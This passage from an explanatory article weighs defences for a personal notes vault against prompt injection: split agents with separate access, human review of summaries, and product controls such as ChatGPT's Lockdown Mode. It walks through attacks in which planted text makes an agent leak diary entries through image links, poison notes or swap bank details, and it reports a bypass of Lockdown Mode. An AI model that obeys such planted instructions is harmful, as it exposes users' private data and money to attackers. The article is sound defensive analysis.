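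Alhindi measured how much such narrow tools help on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. When a verified operating system kernel allowed the agent only the functions its task needed, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 68% to 58%, a drop that could be due to chance. These figures are a best case, because Alhindi took each list of functions from the benchmark's solution. About half of the attacks that still succeeded paid the attacker through a payment function that the task needed. The sender should therefore address drafts only to existing contacts, and the user should type any new address.

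Add-ons need the same limits. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that a skill for agents like OpenClaw gets the agent's full privileges, even if the skill needs only one file. In this vault, a malicious skill installed in the reader could open the clippings but not the diary.

Removing an agent's network access is difficult if the model runs on a company's servers, because the agent needs a connection to reach it. The stolen loan estimate left Claude Cowork through such a connection. In Alhindi's system, a separate relay carries text to the model and adds the access key itself. A relay that accepts only model requests would keep an agent from uploading files to a stranger's account.

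The librarian could also leak diary text through the notes application by putting it in an image address, as Notion AI did. A program can prevent this by refusing any edit that adds a web address not already in the vault, since an existing address cannot contain newly copied text. The librarian must also have no access to plugin settings, which Obsidian stores inside the vault, because some plugins can run commands.

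The design depends on the person who moves summaries from Holding to Notes. If the librarian could open Holding directly, untrusted text would reach an agent that reads the diary and edits notes, as it reached the coordinator in the accounts office. Another agent is a poor substitute for the person. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) explains the old principle that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation, and relays a warning that the principle fails when agents can route approvals through one another.

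### A request that needs all three powers

Suppose the user asks, "Compare the three venues I saved, pick one that suits my plans for June, and write to Ana about it." This task requires access to web pages, the user's diary and email.

The user, or an ordinary program that follows a fixed sequence, first asks the reader for each venue's price, capacity and free dates. The reader writes a three-row table to Holding. The user checks it and moves it to Notes. The librarian compares the table with the diary, chooses a venue and writes a message to Outbox. The sender turns the message into a draft addressed to Ana, and the user reads and sends it.

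If a venue page contains a planted instruction to steal the diary, the reader cannot obey it. The reader could copy the instruction into the table, but a paragraph in a column of prices would be easy to spot. A program could also reject anything in the price column that isn't a number, and then the user would hardly need to check that column.

The page can still contain false information, such as a price that may lead the librarian to the wrong venue, and neither the folder limits nor the format check would reveal it. The user might also approve a message that gives Ana more detail about June than she needs. The design prevents the theft as long as the user reads a short table and a short email, which is much easier than monitoring every step.

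Meta also allows an agent to change its access during a session. A single agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the diary. This would work for choosing the venue but not for sending the mail to Ana, because by then the context would contain both the web pages and the diary.

### A private note that already contains an injection

The design assumes that everything in Notes is trustworthy, which is unlikely after ten years of pasting in text from other sources. An old note on household bills, for example, might include forum text with a hidden instruction to send the diary to an outside address and replace the plumber's bank details.

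When the librarian opens the note, it has all three properties, even if its settings seem to rule this out. It can copy diary entries into Outbox, but the theft will probably fail. The sender cannot address a draft to the attacker, who isn't a contact, and if the entries end up in a draft to Ana, the user has a chance to notice them before sending it.

The changed bank details are more dangerous. The edit stays inside the vault, so the network limits don't stop it, and a version history helps only if the user notices something is wrong. The next time the plumber sends a bill, the user may look up the note and pay the attacker. As in the accounts office, the loss would come later, through a trusted record. The list of edits should therefore put changes to account numbers, addresses and passwords at the top.

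The librarian could also copy the instruction into other notes. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) warns about this kind of silent memory poisoning.

A cautious user would first give the librarian read-only access and have it propose edits. Notes that contain web addresses or pasted passages can go to Clippings until the user has checked them. This sorting is crude, because one paragraph from a forum makes a whole note suspect. Enforced data labels would be more precise for notes that have source records.

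### What the user loses in convenience

A single agent can handle the request about the venues from one sentence, in perhaps a minute. With divided access, the user has to check a table, move a file and send a draft. Questions that cover both clippings and private notes, such as "what have I read or written about sleep?", need two searches and some copying. Overnight jobs stop at the first step that needs a person's review. Meta concedes that its rule doesn't suit background tasks well, because asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

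Checking ten summaries a day would also take about 33 hours a year, at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who were given the clearest approval prompts. Approval fatigue would probably make the checks less reliable long before the year was over.

The agents could exchange more information without a person in between. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software bugs reported by strangers. One agent read the report, and another could change the code but never received the report. With no communication between them, the second agent fixed none of the bugs. When the reading agent could send hints of up to 100 characters, the pair fixed 62.5%, about the same as a single agent with full access (61.2%). Standard attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the single agent and never against the pair.

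The hints work because the agent with the power to act needs little information for its next step, while attacks on strong models tend to need long texts. A detector also checks each hint. But when the researchers wrote attacks for this design, 11 of 232 succeeded (4.7%). Running the two agents also cost about twice as much as running one.

Hu and colleagues report that the pair of agents completed 62.9% of AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with the same model. But the loss of usefulness varied by task, and the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 90.5% with a single agent to 66.7% with the pair.

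Short hints could replace some of the manual work between Holding and Notes. A 4.7% success rate for a determined attacker may be acceptable for edits that a version history can reverse. It is too high for mail, so users should still send each draft themselves.

### Controls in existing products

Few people will set up three operating system accounts for their notes. Products offer simpler controls, each of which covers part of the problem.

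| Control | What it limits | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Most ways to contact outside services | Distort answers |
| Read-only connector | Changes through that connector | Steal what it reads through another tool |
| Per-folder access | Which files the agent can reach | Misuse anything in the folder |
| Local model | Which companies receive the text | Anything the agent's tools allow |

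Lockdown Mode mainly removes C. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In this mode, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Agent Mode and Deep Research are off. These limits do not depend on the model recognising an attack, and cached browsing would block a leak like the one through Notion's web search.

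OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that on personal accounts the setting also blocks live access to connected services and write actions that conflict with its protections. At the June release, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT could still read data it had already synchronised. A user could therefore ask about stored documents but not have ChatGPT file a new one or answer a message.

Under OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, planted text in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak. The setting affects neither memory nor the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. A false memory saved while it is on might therefore take effect later in an unprotected chat, although nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

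TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that the security vendor Check Point had bypassed Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's preview of web code. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers. A fixed limit such as Lockdown Mode is much harder to bypass with a prompt than a model's own judgment, but it blocks only the routes that its developers remembered to close.

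A read-only connector suits tasks such as Summer Yue's, where the agent only had to suggest which messages to delete, but it does not protect the data from theft. OpenAI advises workplace administrators to treat even read actions in trusted apps as a medium risk under Lockdown Mode, because an attacker can use them to obtain sensitive data and send it out by another route. The read-only label also needs periodic checking, since some connectors with that label later gained tools that write.

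Per-folder access limits which private files an agent can reach. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends keeping passwords and private files outside the agent's sandbox, because a manipulated agent can misuse whatever is inside. For someone who keeps clippings and a diary in one vault, restricting access by folder is probably the most useful change available today, since an agent that can open only the clippings cannot leak the diary. But the user has to sort the files first and check that no folder link leads to the private ones.

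### Why a local model does not stop injection

A local model runs on the user's own computer, so the user can ask about a diary without sending it to an AI company. This improves privacy but removes none of the three properties.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes prompt injection to the model receiving trusted and untrusted text as a single sequence. This happens wherever the model runs, so a local agent with a mail tool can still follow instructions in a clipped web page and email the user's diary to a stranger.

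Running the whole agent locally can increase the damage from a prompt injection. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that such agents can reach the computer's files, command line and browser, so a successful injection can expose data that a web-based assistant never had. Models that fit on a home computer are also usually smaller than the best hosted ones, and Notion warns that this may make them easier to mislead.

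A local model makes the three-agent vault easier to secure because the reader and the librarian don't need a relay to a model provider and can run with the network switched off. Giving either agent a web or mail tool restores the connection and ends that protection.
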